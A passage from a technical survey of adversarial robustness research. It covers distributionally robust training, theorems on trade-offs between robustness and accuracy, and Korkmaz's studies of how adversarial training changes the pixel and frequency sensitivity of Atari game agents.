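$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\left\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\right\}$$

If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds the true worst case. PGD offers no such assurance. The requirement of smoothness rules out ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero, so they use a smooth substitute. For bounded losses, they then prove that with high probability

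$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\text{error}$$

where the zᵢ are the training examples. If the average of φ is 0.20, γ is 2 and ρ is 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.22 plus the error term under every distribution in the set.

The guarantee's error term shrinks as the data grow, but it can be prohibitively large for deep networks. The guarantee also requires a high penalty on perturbations, which keeps them small. For large perturbations, Sinha and colleagues concede that the method is a heuristic like any other. In their classification experiments, the adversary can't change an example's label, so they assume that the correct label stays the same when the input is perturbed.

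The guarantee also depends on the choice of cost, because it covers only distribution shifts that are small under that cost. Making an 84 × 84 frame ten levels brighter moves it by 3.29 in the ℓ2 norm, and squaring that distance gives a cost of nearly 11. A budget of about 0.11 lets the adversary change every pixel of every frame by one level, or make one frame in a hundred ten levels brighter. A shift that makes every frame ten levels brighter is therefore far outside the set.

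Sinha and colleagues also tried the idea on an agent that balances a pole on a cart. During training, the adversary replaced each next state with a worse one nearby. The researchers then changed the physics and recorded how many steps the agent lasted, up to a maximum of 400:

| Environment | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
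| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents scored 400 when the changes made the task easier. The result supports a link between training against small disturbances and robustness to large changes in physics. But this adversary altered the system's next state rather than the agent's observations, so it resembles RARL more than SA-DQN. The agent also stored its values in a table, not a neural network.

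### When robustness costs accuracy

Making a network robust to small perturbations may not make it robust to other changes, and several theorems show that doing so can cause harm.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) consider an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are each random with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

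With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 is much too small to change the sign of x₁.

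They prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The theorem covers every possible classifier and holds even with unlimited data. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% with or without the attack. In a second theorem, about a linear support vector machine, Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training finds this classifier, while standard training ends up above 99% on clean data and below 1% under attack. They assume there that p is at most 0.975 and η at least 4/√d.

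How much robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on the data and the attack budget. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) find that for ℓ∞ attacks the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the budget ε in the worst case they consider. Halving the budget would then cut the loss to about a quarter, and for small budgets a robust classifier could in theory be almost perfectly accurate. In the artificial task, an adversary with a tenth of the budget could do the same damage only if there were a million weak features instead of 10,000.

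The first theorem compares accuracy with and without an attack, on data from a single distribution. The effect of a distribution shift depends on which features change. If the correlation between x₁ and the label reverses, the robust classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%, while the classifier that averages the weak features stays at 99.9%. If the weak features reverse instead, the averaging classifier's accuracy collapses and the robust classifier is unaffected. We can't tell from the theorem which of these features is the relevant one.

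### Ignoring changes that matter

A smooth policy keeps its action when the input changes slightly, but sometimes a slight change calls for a different action. Tramèr and colleagues study excessive invariance, their term for a classifier keeping its answer when the correct answer has changed.

Suppose the nearest image with a different true label lies at a distance ε* from some image. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within a larger distance must be wrong about that neighbour. If its answer is constant only within a smaller distance, it may still be wrong about images further away that have the same true label. One could avoid both errors with a distance measure that places every image with the same label closer than every image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, since one could then label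 any new image by copying its nearest labelled neighbour. This also applies to perceptual measures such as LPIPS.

The researchers tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An algorithm altered 100 test images by at most 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel to make them look like other digits, and one of the researchers altered more by hand. Forty people labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21% of the algorithm's images at 0.3, 37% of its images at 0.4, and 88% of the images altered by hand at 0.4.

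A standard classifier matched people's labels on 33% of the images they relabelled after perturbations of up to 0.3, and a classifier adversarially trained at 0.3 matched none. Another model, proven to be at least 87% accurate under all perturbations up to 0.4, matched people's labels on only 12% of the images altered by hand within that limit. The proof was correct, but it counted the original label as the right answer for every perturbed image.

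Tramèr and colleagues explain how a classifier can be this rigid and still pass its tests. In their model, the true label depends only on a feature of size ½. A second feature, of size 1, almost always agrees with the label in the cleaned-up dataset used for training and testing, but is nearly useless outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is nearly perfect on that dataset even against perturbations of 0.99, although a perturbation of just over 0.5 can change the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels plays a similar role for the digit 8.

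The usual Atari budget is 1/255 per pixel, about a hundredth of an MNIST budget of 0.4, and a change that small can't visibly move the ball in Pong. The danger is greater for robots, where a budget of 0.15 on the rescaled sensor readings might cover two postures that need different corrections. But a small budget doesn't guarantee safety. On MNIST, even classifiers trained against perturbations below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended classifier.

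### Two cues

A smaller example shows how adversarial training can choose the wrong feature. A classifier has to predict a label of +1 or −1 from two cues:

- The core cue has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label.
- The spurious cue has size 3 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time.

The adversary may move each cue by up to 1.5. It can therefore turn a core cue of +1 into −0.5, but it can only reduce a spurious cue of +3 to +1.5. A classifier that uses the sign of the core cue is always right on clean data and always wrong under attack. One that uses the sign of the spurious cue is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

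Now let the classifier add the cues together, with weight a on the core cue and weight b on the spurious one, neither of them negative. When both cues are right, its worst-case margin is

$$a+3b-1.5(a+b)=1.5b-0.5a$$

which is positive only if b is more than a third of a. But with such weights, the spurious cue outvotes the core cue whenever they disagree. Every weighted sum that reaches 90% under attack is therefore also limited to 90% on clean data. If the spurious correlation reverses, so that this cue is right only 10% of the time, accuracy drops to 10%.

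If the sizes are swapped, the core cue has size 3 and the spurious cue has size 1. The adversary can then no longer change the sign of the core cue, and the core rule is right every time, with or without an attack. Adversarial training now favours the core cue, which also stays reliable under the shift.

| Sizes | Rule | Clean | Under attack | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1, spurious 3 | Core cue | 100% | 0% | 100% |
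| | Spurious cue | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Core 3, spurious 1 | Core cue | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Spurious cue | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The adversary, budget and correlations were the same both times. Adversarial training selects features by margin rather than relevance. A feature's margin is how far the adversary would have to move it to reverse its sign. The faint texture on the coin corresponds to the small core cue, and the large wall at the end of the level corresponds to the large spurious cue.

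The result depends on the classifier being a weighted sum. A more flexible rule could use the core cue whenever its size is above 0.5 and the spurious cue otherwise. With the original sizes, this rule is 100% accurate on clean data, 90% under attack, and 100% on clean data after the reversal. No rule can do better than 90% under attack, because the adversary can always set the core cue to zero. A neural network could represent the flexible rule, but training on worst-case accuracy alone would not favor it over the spurious rule, because both have the same worst-case accuracy.

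### Reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove a more general result for linear regression. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, and that the target depends only on the core features plus noise. Under an attack with budget ε in the ℓp norm, the expected squared loss becomes

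$$L(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\left(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

where θ holds the model's weights, σ_θ is its typical error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The norm q is the dual of p, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversary in effect makes the model pay for large weights, and the norm decides which weights count as large.

Suppose three spurious features are almost exact copies of one core feature. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ¼ on each of the four, with nearly the same output:

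- Against an ℓ2 attack, the penalty depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights. This is 1 for the core feature alone and √(4 × 1/16) = ½ for the four together, so spreading the weight over spurious features halves the penalty.
- Against an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way. But if a spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same output, and the penalty drops to a third.

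This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' calculations, in which training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks increased reliance on spurious features of any size, while training against ℓ∞ attacks increased it only when the spurious features were larger than the core ones.

They then examined 20 image classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one test they gave objects new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one. The further a classifier's accuracy falls from same-class to random backgrounds, the more it relies on the background. Nine of the ten classifiers trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger drop than the standard ones, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks did. For one network, the relative drop was 18.9% after ℓ2 training and 9.7% after standard training.

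The adversarially trained classifiers kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy as standard ones on images with blur or noise, which degrade both object and background. They kept a smaller share than standard classifiers on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, which break the usual correlations without damaging the image.

Moayeri and colleagues admit that core and spurious features often overlap in practice, and that their theory describes the goal of adversarial training more than what it achieves with limited data. They also can't explain why ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds. Researchers usually train Atari agents against ℓ∞ perturbations, for which the evidence of harm is weakest.

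A more recent theoretical paper, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), studies linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. It varies how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label and how separable each feature is, meaning how far apart its values are for the two classes relative to their spread. Small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy under a shift when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate. If the spurious feature was easier to separate and the correlation was strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could do harm.

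Wang and colleagues simplify adversarial training to make the mathematics tractable. They train one classifier, use it to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the result. Ordinary adversarial training showed the same pattern in their experiments, but those experiments used only synthetic data because separability is hard to measure in real images.

### What changes for policies

These trade-off theorems are about predictors whose outputs don't affect their data. Policies differ from such predictors in several ways, some of which could strengthen the trade-off and others weaken it.

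A classifier with 99% accuracy mislabels one image in a hundred. An agent with the same accuracy succeeds only 37% of the time at a task that needs 100 correct decisions in a row, because errors accumulate.

The data also depend on the policy. An agent that always runs along the wall may rarely see frames where the wall is misleading, so its behaviour strengthens the spurious correlation. An adversary that pushes it off course might break the correlation, or make the agent so cautious that it sees even less of the level. The Wasserstein approach has the same difficulty, because the size of the set around the data changes as the policy does. Sinha and colleagues therefore couldn't set a comparable budget for the fast gradient method in their cart-pole experiment.

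Several actions may be equally good. For example, an agent can often go around an obstacle on either side, so it may be able to choose the action that remains correct under perturbation without losing any return.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, assume that no allowed perturbation can turn one state into another that calls for a different optimal action. Under this assumption, some policy achieves both the best ordinary return and the best worst-case return, so the two goals do not conflict in principle. The assumption rules out exactly the cases that Tramèr and colleagues constructed for digits.

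Training doesn't necessarily find this policy. Li, Lv and colleagues compared standard policy optimisation with a version that trains against the strongest adversary. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score across six attacks.

| Robot | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 |
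| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 |

The BARPO paper attributes the loss of return to the difficulty of optimizing the policy, not to the robustness objective itself. Training against the strongest adversary creates many local optima where the policy is robust but mediocre, and gradient methods get stuck there. BARPO adjusts the adversary's strength to avoid these optima, and it consistently did better than plain adversarial training. The size of the loss seems to depend on the algorithm, since ATLA with memory and the SA penalty still scored 5,359 on Ant without an attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

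Even a policy that reached the shared optimum would be optimal only for the physics it trained in.

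## How adversarial training changes what Atari agents are sensitive to

The theorems about classifiers don't establish what adversarial training does to an agent that plays a game from screen images. Korkmaz studied this in 2021 by comparing standard Atari agents with ones trained by SA-DQN.

### Spatial frequency

A perturbation is an image, and its spatial frequency describes how quickly its brightness varies from place to place. A gentle fade from dark on the left to light on the right has a low spatial frequency, while stripes one pixel wide have the highest frequency the image can contain. The Fourier transform breaks any image into waves of different frequencies and directions and gives the strength of each.

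In a frame 84 pixels wide, frequency 1 means one full wave across the frame, and frequency 42 means the brightness alternates from each pixel to the next. Frequency 0 is a uniform change, so brightening the whole screen evenly affects only frequency 0. Moving the picture sideways by a pixel mostly alters the edges of objects, which involves much higher frequencies.

Korkmaz applied it to the minimal perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For each frequency f, Korkmaz added up the energy, or squared strength, of the waves whose higher frequency (across or down) is f:

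$$\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{\max(|u|,|v|)=f}\left|\hat\eta(u,v)\right|^2$$

Here η̂(u,v) is the strength of the wave with u cycles across the frame and v cycles down it. Each f from 1 to 41 has 8f such waves, so a perturbation spread evenly over all the waves has 20 times as much energy at f = 20 as at f = 1.

In all three games, the perturbations for the SA-DQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the standard agents. Korkmaz concluded that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations.

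The result could also come from a loss of sensitivity at high frequencies. Suppose an agent's preferred action leads the next best by 1, and this lead falls by 1 for each unit of a low-frequency wave and by 5 for each unit of a high-frequency wave. The smallest perturbation that removes the lead combines the low-frequency and high-frequency waves in a ratio of 1 to 5, which puts about 96% of its energy at the high frequency.

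If adversarial training reduces the 5 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the ratio becomes 1 to 0.5, and 80% of the energy is at the low frequency. The agent is as sensitive to the low-frequency wave as before, but an attacker needs a perturbation about four and a half times as long. The spectrum of a minimal perturbation therefore shows only an agent's relative sensitivity to different frequencies. Testing whether the agent has become more sensitive to low frequencies in absolute terms requires adding low-frequency waves of a fixed size to both agents' frames and comparing the results.

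The two sets of perturbations may also come from different kinds of frames. A tiny perturbation changes a standard agent's action in nearly any frame, but it changes an SA-DQN agent's action only in frames where training failed to make the agent robust. The SA-DQN agent's minimal perturbations below 1/255 therefore come from those frames, which may not be typical.

### The same shift in image classifiers

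Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had already run such a direct test on image classifiers. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 photographs, each with an ℓ2 size of 4, and recorded the error rate. The standard classifier was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one was far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. With noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, at an ℓ2 size of 8, the standard classifier made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

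High frequencies contain information that standard networks can use. Yin and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on ImageNet photographs with everything except high-frequency detail removed. The pictures looked nearly blank to people, but the classifier still got more than 50% of them right. A small perturbation can easily overwrite such faint detail, so adversarial training makes a network rely on it less.

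Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for their standard classifier were spread evenly over the frequencies, while those for their adversarially trained classifier were concentrated at low frequencies, as Korkmaz later found for adversarially trained game agents. But Yin and colleagues warn that these statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

They also measured accuracy on altered photographs. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies. Noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies, and blur removes high-frequency detail.

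| Photographs | Standard classifier | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (as in poor light) | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

The adversarially trained classifier did better than the standard one under noise and blur, but worse under fog and reduced contrast. However, adversarial training had already lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by nine points. Under reduced contrast it kept 88% of its ordinary accuracy, slightly more than the standard classifier's 85%. Fog is the clearer case of reduced robustness, because the adversarially trained classifier kept 83% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 93% for the standard classifier.

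Frequency alone doesn't fully explain robustness to low-frequency changes either. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same spectrum as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in fog, with accuracy in the thickest fog falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) accordingly treats the gain at high frequencies as established but describes robustness to low-frequency changes as less straightforward.

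Applying these results to Atari requires some caution. Photographs are mostly smooth, whereas a Pong frame has hard edges and a ball a few pixels wide that has much of its energy at high frequencies. An agent insensitive to high frequencies could locate the ball only roughly. In the 2023 paper on natural changes, Korkmaz compared the spectra of several such changes with those of attacks in Riverraid, and argued that training against high-frequency changes makes agents more vulnerable in another part of the spectrum. Testing that claim requires measuring the agents' scores.

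### Deleting one pixel at a time

A spectrum doesn't show where on the screen an agent is sensitive. For that, Korkmaz introduced KMAP, which sets one pixel of a frame s to zero and records how much worse the agent's new choice is. If Z_{ij}(s) is the frame with the pixel in row i and column j set to zero, and a* is the agent's action on the original frame, then

$$K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q\left(s,\;\arg\max_a Q(Z_{ij}(s),a)\right)$$

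The agent chooses its new action from the altered frame, but KMAP scores that action with the original frame's Q-values, because deleting a pixel does not change the state of the game.

A pixel appears on the map only if deleting it changes the agent's action. In the Pong frame, "down" is worth 0.62 and "stay" 0.60. If deleting one pixel changes these values to 0.58 and 0.59, the agent stays instead, and K is 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02. If deleting another pixel changes them to 0.40 and 0.39, the agent still goes down and K is 0, although both values have fallen by about a third.

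To measure how widely the sensitivity is spread, Korkmaz divides the ℓ1 norm of the map, the sum of its entries, by the ℓ2 norm. If n pixels have equal values and the rest are zero, this ratio is √n. It ranges from 1 for a single pixel to 84 for a perfectly even map of 84 × 84 pixels. The last two columns show the square of the ratio, which is the number of equally sensitive pixels that would produce the same ratio.

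| Game | Ratio, standard | Ratio, SA-DQN | Equivalent pixels, standard | Equivalent pixels, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 | 4 |

In every game, adversarial training concentrated the sensitivity in far fewer pixels. This is plausible because SA-DQN training widens the preferred action's lead, so deleting one pixel is less likely to change which action the agent prefers. The result is not certified, however, because deleting a white pixel changes its value from 1 to 0, which is 255 times the budget used in SA-DQN training.

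The ratio also stays the same if every entry of the map doubles, so it can be used to compare agents whose Q-values are on different scales, but it doesn't show how much harm the deletions do. Four pixels with entries of 0.001 each give the same ratio as four with entries of 5.

Korkmaz's other measure of spread does depend on the scale of the map's entries. It turns the map into probabilities with a softmax, which gives larger entries exponentially more weight, and takes the entropy, which can be at most ln 7,056, or about 8.86. The entropy and the ratio sometimes give very different results. The standard agent's map for BankHeist has an entropy of 0.0055, which corresponds to about one pixel, while the ratio corresponds to 1,475. The SA-DQN agent's map for Pong has an entropy of 8.57, which corresponds to about 5,200 pixels, while the ratio corresponds to four.

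The discrepancy comes from the softmax, which gives entries of 0.01 and 0 nearly equal weights but gives entries of 10 and 0 weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. A map with small entries therefore looks evenly spread whatever its pattern, and one with large entries looks concentrated, so the ratio is the safer measure for comparing agents.

### Why HMAP barely differs

As a comparison, Korkmaz computed a second map, HMAP, which turns the Q-values into action probabilities π and measures the cross-entropy between those for the original frame and those for the altered one:

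$$H(i,j)=-\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,\log\pi(Z_{ij}(s),a)$$

The agents are almost indistinguishable by this measure. The ratio is between 83.9 and 84.0 for both kinds of training in all four games, close to the maximum. Korkmaz prefers KMAP because HMAP registers changes in probability that may not change the agent's decision.

Another possible reason is that the formula includes the same large constant in every entry, the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. If the probabilities for two actions are 0.6 and 0.4, a pixel that has no effect still gets an entry of 0.673, while a pixel whose deletion makes the actions equally likely gets 0.693. The map looks flat even if the agent reacts strongly to a few pixels. Subtracting the constant would leave the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for the first pixel and 0.020 for the second. HMAP's near-identical ratios are therefore weak evidence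 that the agents have similar sensitivities.

### Where the sensitive pixels are

The maps differ from game to game. In RoadRunner, the standard agent's sensitive pixels lie in several rows that the agent can never enter. After adversarial training, the sensitive pixels lie in a single column elsewhere. Korkmaz calls the first pattern intriguing, but those rows may still be relevant, since scenery there could show how far the agent has travelled.

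In BankHeist, each agent is sensitive to a small area around the fuel gauge. The standard agent's area covers rows 3 to 7 and columns 23 to 25, and the SA-DQN agent's covers rows 6 to 10 and columns 29 to 31. The areas don't overlap, but Korkmaz considers the patterns similar enough to say that sensitivity to these features survives adversarial training. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so a good player would also look at the gauge. This sensitivity is hard to count as a failure of feature robustness without knowing whether the agents respond sensibly to the fuel level.

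The contrast is most striking in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The standard agent's sensitive pixels lie in the part of the picture where the agent moves, while the SA-DQN agent's sensitive pixels form a regular grid with no obvious connection to the game. Korkmaz hypothesises that adversarial training separates an agent's vulnerabilities from the features that matter for playing well.

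The grid may have a more ordinary cause. The first layer of a DQN usually moves its filters across the picture four pixels at a time, so some pixels fall under more of the filters' strongest weights than others, in a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. If adversarial training removed most of the other sensitivity, this pattern might become visible. A simple test would be to train the same agent with a different filter spacing and check whether the grid changes with it. Korkmaz reports no such test.

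### Perturbations from another game

In the 2022 study of shared adversarial features, Korkmaz also tested whether adversarially trained agents remain sensitive to patterns that harm standard agents. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for a standard agent and added it to every frame that an SA-DQN agent received, which requires no access to the SA-DQN agent. Huang and colleagues had found that perturbations transfer between policies trained for the same game, but some of Korkmaz's perturbations came from a different game. The table gives the share of the score lost.

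| SA-DQN agent's game | Random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| Pong | 1.9% | 100% | 65.9% |
| BankHeist | 6.1% | 75.8% | 24.1% |

Perturbations from an agent trained to play CrazyClimber, a game about climbing a building, reduced the RoadRunner agent's score by 54.6% and the Pong agent's by 65.9%. The standard errors over ten episodes are at most seven points, so chance variation between episodes does not explain losses this large.

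Random noise of the same ℓ2 length did little harm, but this is a weak comparison. In a space of 28,224 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/168, so almost none of the noise acts along a direction the agent is sensitive to. The comparison shows that the perturbation isn't an arbitrary pattern, but not that it has anything to do with what the agents learned. If adversarially trained agents are especially sensitive to low frequencies, many smooth patterns might do as much harm. A better control would be a pattern that has the same spectrum and number of altered pixels but didn't come from a trained network.

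It is also unclear whether the perturbations stay within the limit of 1/255 per pixel used to train SA-DQN, because Korkmaz chose an ℓ2 length at which random noise had no significant effect but doesn't give its value. A perturbation within that limit can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.66, but one of the same length spread evenly over only 100 input entries changes each by 0.066, about 17 times the limit. An SA-DQN agent could score badly under such a perturbation and still be robust to the ones it was trained to resist.

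SA-DQN agents seem to keep some protection against perturbations from another game, since they lost less of their score than standard agents did. Standard agents lost 82% or 92% in RoadRunner and 95% or 97% in Pong, depending on the attack that produced the perturbation. The comparison is rough because Korkmaz doesn't say which games and attacks produced each SA-DQN figure.

A linear policy shows how one pattern can do harm in every frame. It multiplies each pixel by a weight for each action, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Adding a fixed pattern to the frame changes an action's total by the same amount whatever else is on the screen. If the pattern is strong enough and resembles the weights for a bad action, the agent chooses that action every time. Korkmaz proves this for cases where the weights for different actions are not too similar.

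In JamesBond, a standard agent lost 10% of its score when the attack computed a new perturbation for every frame, but 61% when it reused one perturbation from another episode. The reused perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which prevented it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The damage depends on the rules of the game as well as on the network.

This account explains why a pattern carries over from frame to frame, but not why it carries over from CrazyClimber to RoadRunner. Korkmaz attributes this to non-robust features that Atari games have in common, but it could also come from the networks' similar architecture. In RoadRunner, the perturbation from CrazyClimber did more harm than the one from RoadRunner itself, which is surprising if the harm comes from features that help in RoadRunner. Korkmaz found similar transfer in Pong between four variants of DQN,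 but these variants have much in common, so a network with a completely different structure would be a better test.

The results do not establish Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarially trained and standard agents share the "exact same" sensitive directions, because a pattern can harm two agents without being the direction to which either is most sensitive.

### Sensitivity over many frames

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method to find the direction to which an agent is most consistently sensitive. The method, RA-NLD, works on the frames the agent meets as it plays:

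1. In each frame sᵢ, it notes the agent's preferred action.
2. It computes the gradient gᵢ, which points in the direction in pixel space that reduces the probability of that action fastest.
3. It looks for the single direction that best matches the gradients of all n frames.

The result, called the principal non-Lipschitz direction, is

$$\mathcal G=\arg\max_{\|z\|_2=1}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\langle z,g_i\rangle^2$$

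which is the first principal component of the gradients, computed without subtracting their mean. It has one value for each pixel, so one can display it as a picture.

Squaring the gradients before averaging them keeps opposite signs from cancelling out. Suppose each frame has two pixels, and three frames give the gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0, 1/3), which misleadingly points to the second pixel. The average squared gradient is 8/3 for the first pixel and 1/3 for the second, so RA-NLD correctly identifies the first.

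A second measure shows how far the direction moves when conditions change. It scores, from 0 to 1, how well the direction 𝒢′ found under the new conditions accounts for the original gradients compared with the original 𝒢. In the example, if 𝒢′ pointed to the second pixel, the score would be (1/3)/(8/3) = 0.125.

Even when the images are unchanged, the direction is more stable in some games than in others. Comparing two separate sets of ordinary episodes gave a score of 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist and 0.77 in RoadRunner, but only 0.49 in Pong, so one set of Pong episodes doesn't reliably show what the agent will be sensitive to in the next. With changed brightness and contrast, the scores fell to 0.87 in Freeway, 0.31 in BankHeist, 0.44 in RoadRunner and 0.17 in Pong.

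When Korkmaz applied the method to SA-DQN agents in the same four games, the sensitive pixels were more concentrated than in standard agents and lay in different places. This agrees with the KMAP results, which came from a different calculation. But Korkmaz compares the two kinds of training by eye, and in Pong the directions vary a lot between runs of a single agent.

Korkmaz also recorded the size of the gradient in each frame to see how sensitivity varies over time. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the gradient size stayed close to its average for the standard agents but varied much more for the SA-DQN agents, with sudden jumps that Korkmaz calls "extreme instability".

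However, the plots use standardised gradients, so they show how much an agent's sensitivity varies between frames but not how high it is. Suppose a standard agent has a sensitivity of 10 in every frame, and an SA-DQN agent has a sensitivity of 0.1 in most frames and 5 in a few. The SA-DQN agent's sensitivity varies far more, but it is never as vulnerable as the standard agent. The spikes would still be useful to an attacker who can choose when to strike, because attacking a few well-chosen frames can decide a game.

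In the 2024 study, the Fourier transform of the principal direction was more evenly spread for the SA-DQN agents, and its larger values extended along a different axis, so this study doesn't simply confirm the shift to low frequencies either. Korkmaz transformed the smallest perturbation that changes an action in the 2021 study, and a direction that summarises gradients over many frames in the 2024 study. The two could have different spectra for the same agent, so "adversarial training makes agents sensitive to low frequencies" is too broad a summary of the evidence.

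### From sensitivity to feature use

KMAP's sensitivity maps can miss features that an agent relies on. If the ball covers several pixels, the agent can still find it when one is set to zero, so its pixels may all be missing from the map. A black pixel can't appear either, because its value is already zero.

KMAP can also highlight pixels that the agent doesn't use. A black dot on a pale road may never occur in the game, and the network has had no training on such a picture. If the agent swerves, it may be reacting to the dot as if it were an object, even if it never used the bare road that the dot replaced. RA-NLD avoids this problem because it uses the slope at the original frame, but a steep slope may still indicate a blind spot.

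Less sensitivity is also not always better. An agent that presses the same button in every frame has an empty KMAP, and a good Pong agent should be sensitive to the ball. The SA-DQN agent's map for Pong is equivalent to only four pixels. This could mean that the agent has learned to follow the ball or that it depends on a few meaningless pixels, and the ratio would be the same in both cases.

A more informative experiment would change an object in a way that could happen in the game. One could edit the fuel gauge in BankHeist to show a nearly empty tank, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent behaves as though it were short of fuel. If it also did so when the gauge was fainter or slightly blurred, that would be evidence that it uses the gauge robustly.

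All the evidence on game agents in these studies also comes from one author, one method of adversarial training and a handful of games. The results for adversarially trained agents cover only Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong, the games on which Zhang and colleagues first tested SA-DQN. RADIAL, which stayed robust at larger perturbations than SA-DQN in Pong, might produce quite different maps. The KMAP table gives one figure per game for each kind of training, so it doesn't show how much two standard agents would differ if they only started from different random weights. Yin and colleagues independently support the shift in frequency, but only for image classifiers.

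*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz's later summary of this work, concludes that adversarially trained policies are neither safe nor robust. The sensitivity studies support a narrower claim, that SA-DQN agents remain vulnerable to some perturbations and are often most sensitive to different pixels than standard agents are. This is compatible with their high scores under PGD at 1/255, because an agent can withstand nearly every attack within that budget and still be vulnerable to larger changes in a few pixels it depends on.

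## Game agents under brightness changes, blur and unseen levels

Sensitivity maps show where an Atari agent is vulnerable, but not how many points it loses when the whole screen gets brighter or the game generates a new level. Korkmaz (2023) measured those losses by letting agents play, as did Oikarinen and colleagues in their Procgen experiments. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Korkmaz concludes that standard training produces more robust agents than adversarial training does, while Oikarinen and colleagues report that adversarial training increases robustness even on unseen levels.

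### Six natural changes

Korkmaz compared standard agents with agents trained by SA-DQN (in its double-DQN version, SA-DDQN) and by RADIAL. The agents played BankHeist and Pong while one of six natural changes altered every frame:

- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value is multiplied by 1.2 in BankHeist or 1.7 in Pong, and 40 is added.
- Compression artefacts: the frame loses fine detail and gains blocky edges, as in a heavily compressed photograph.
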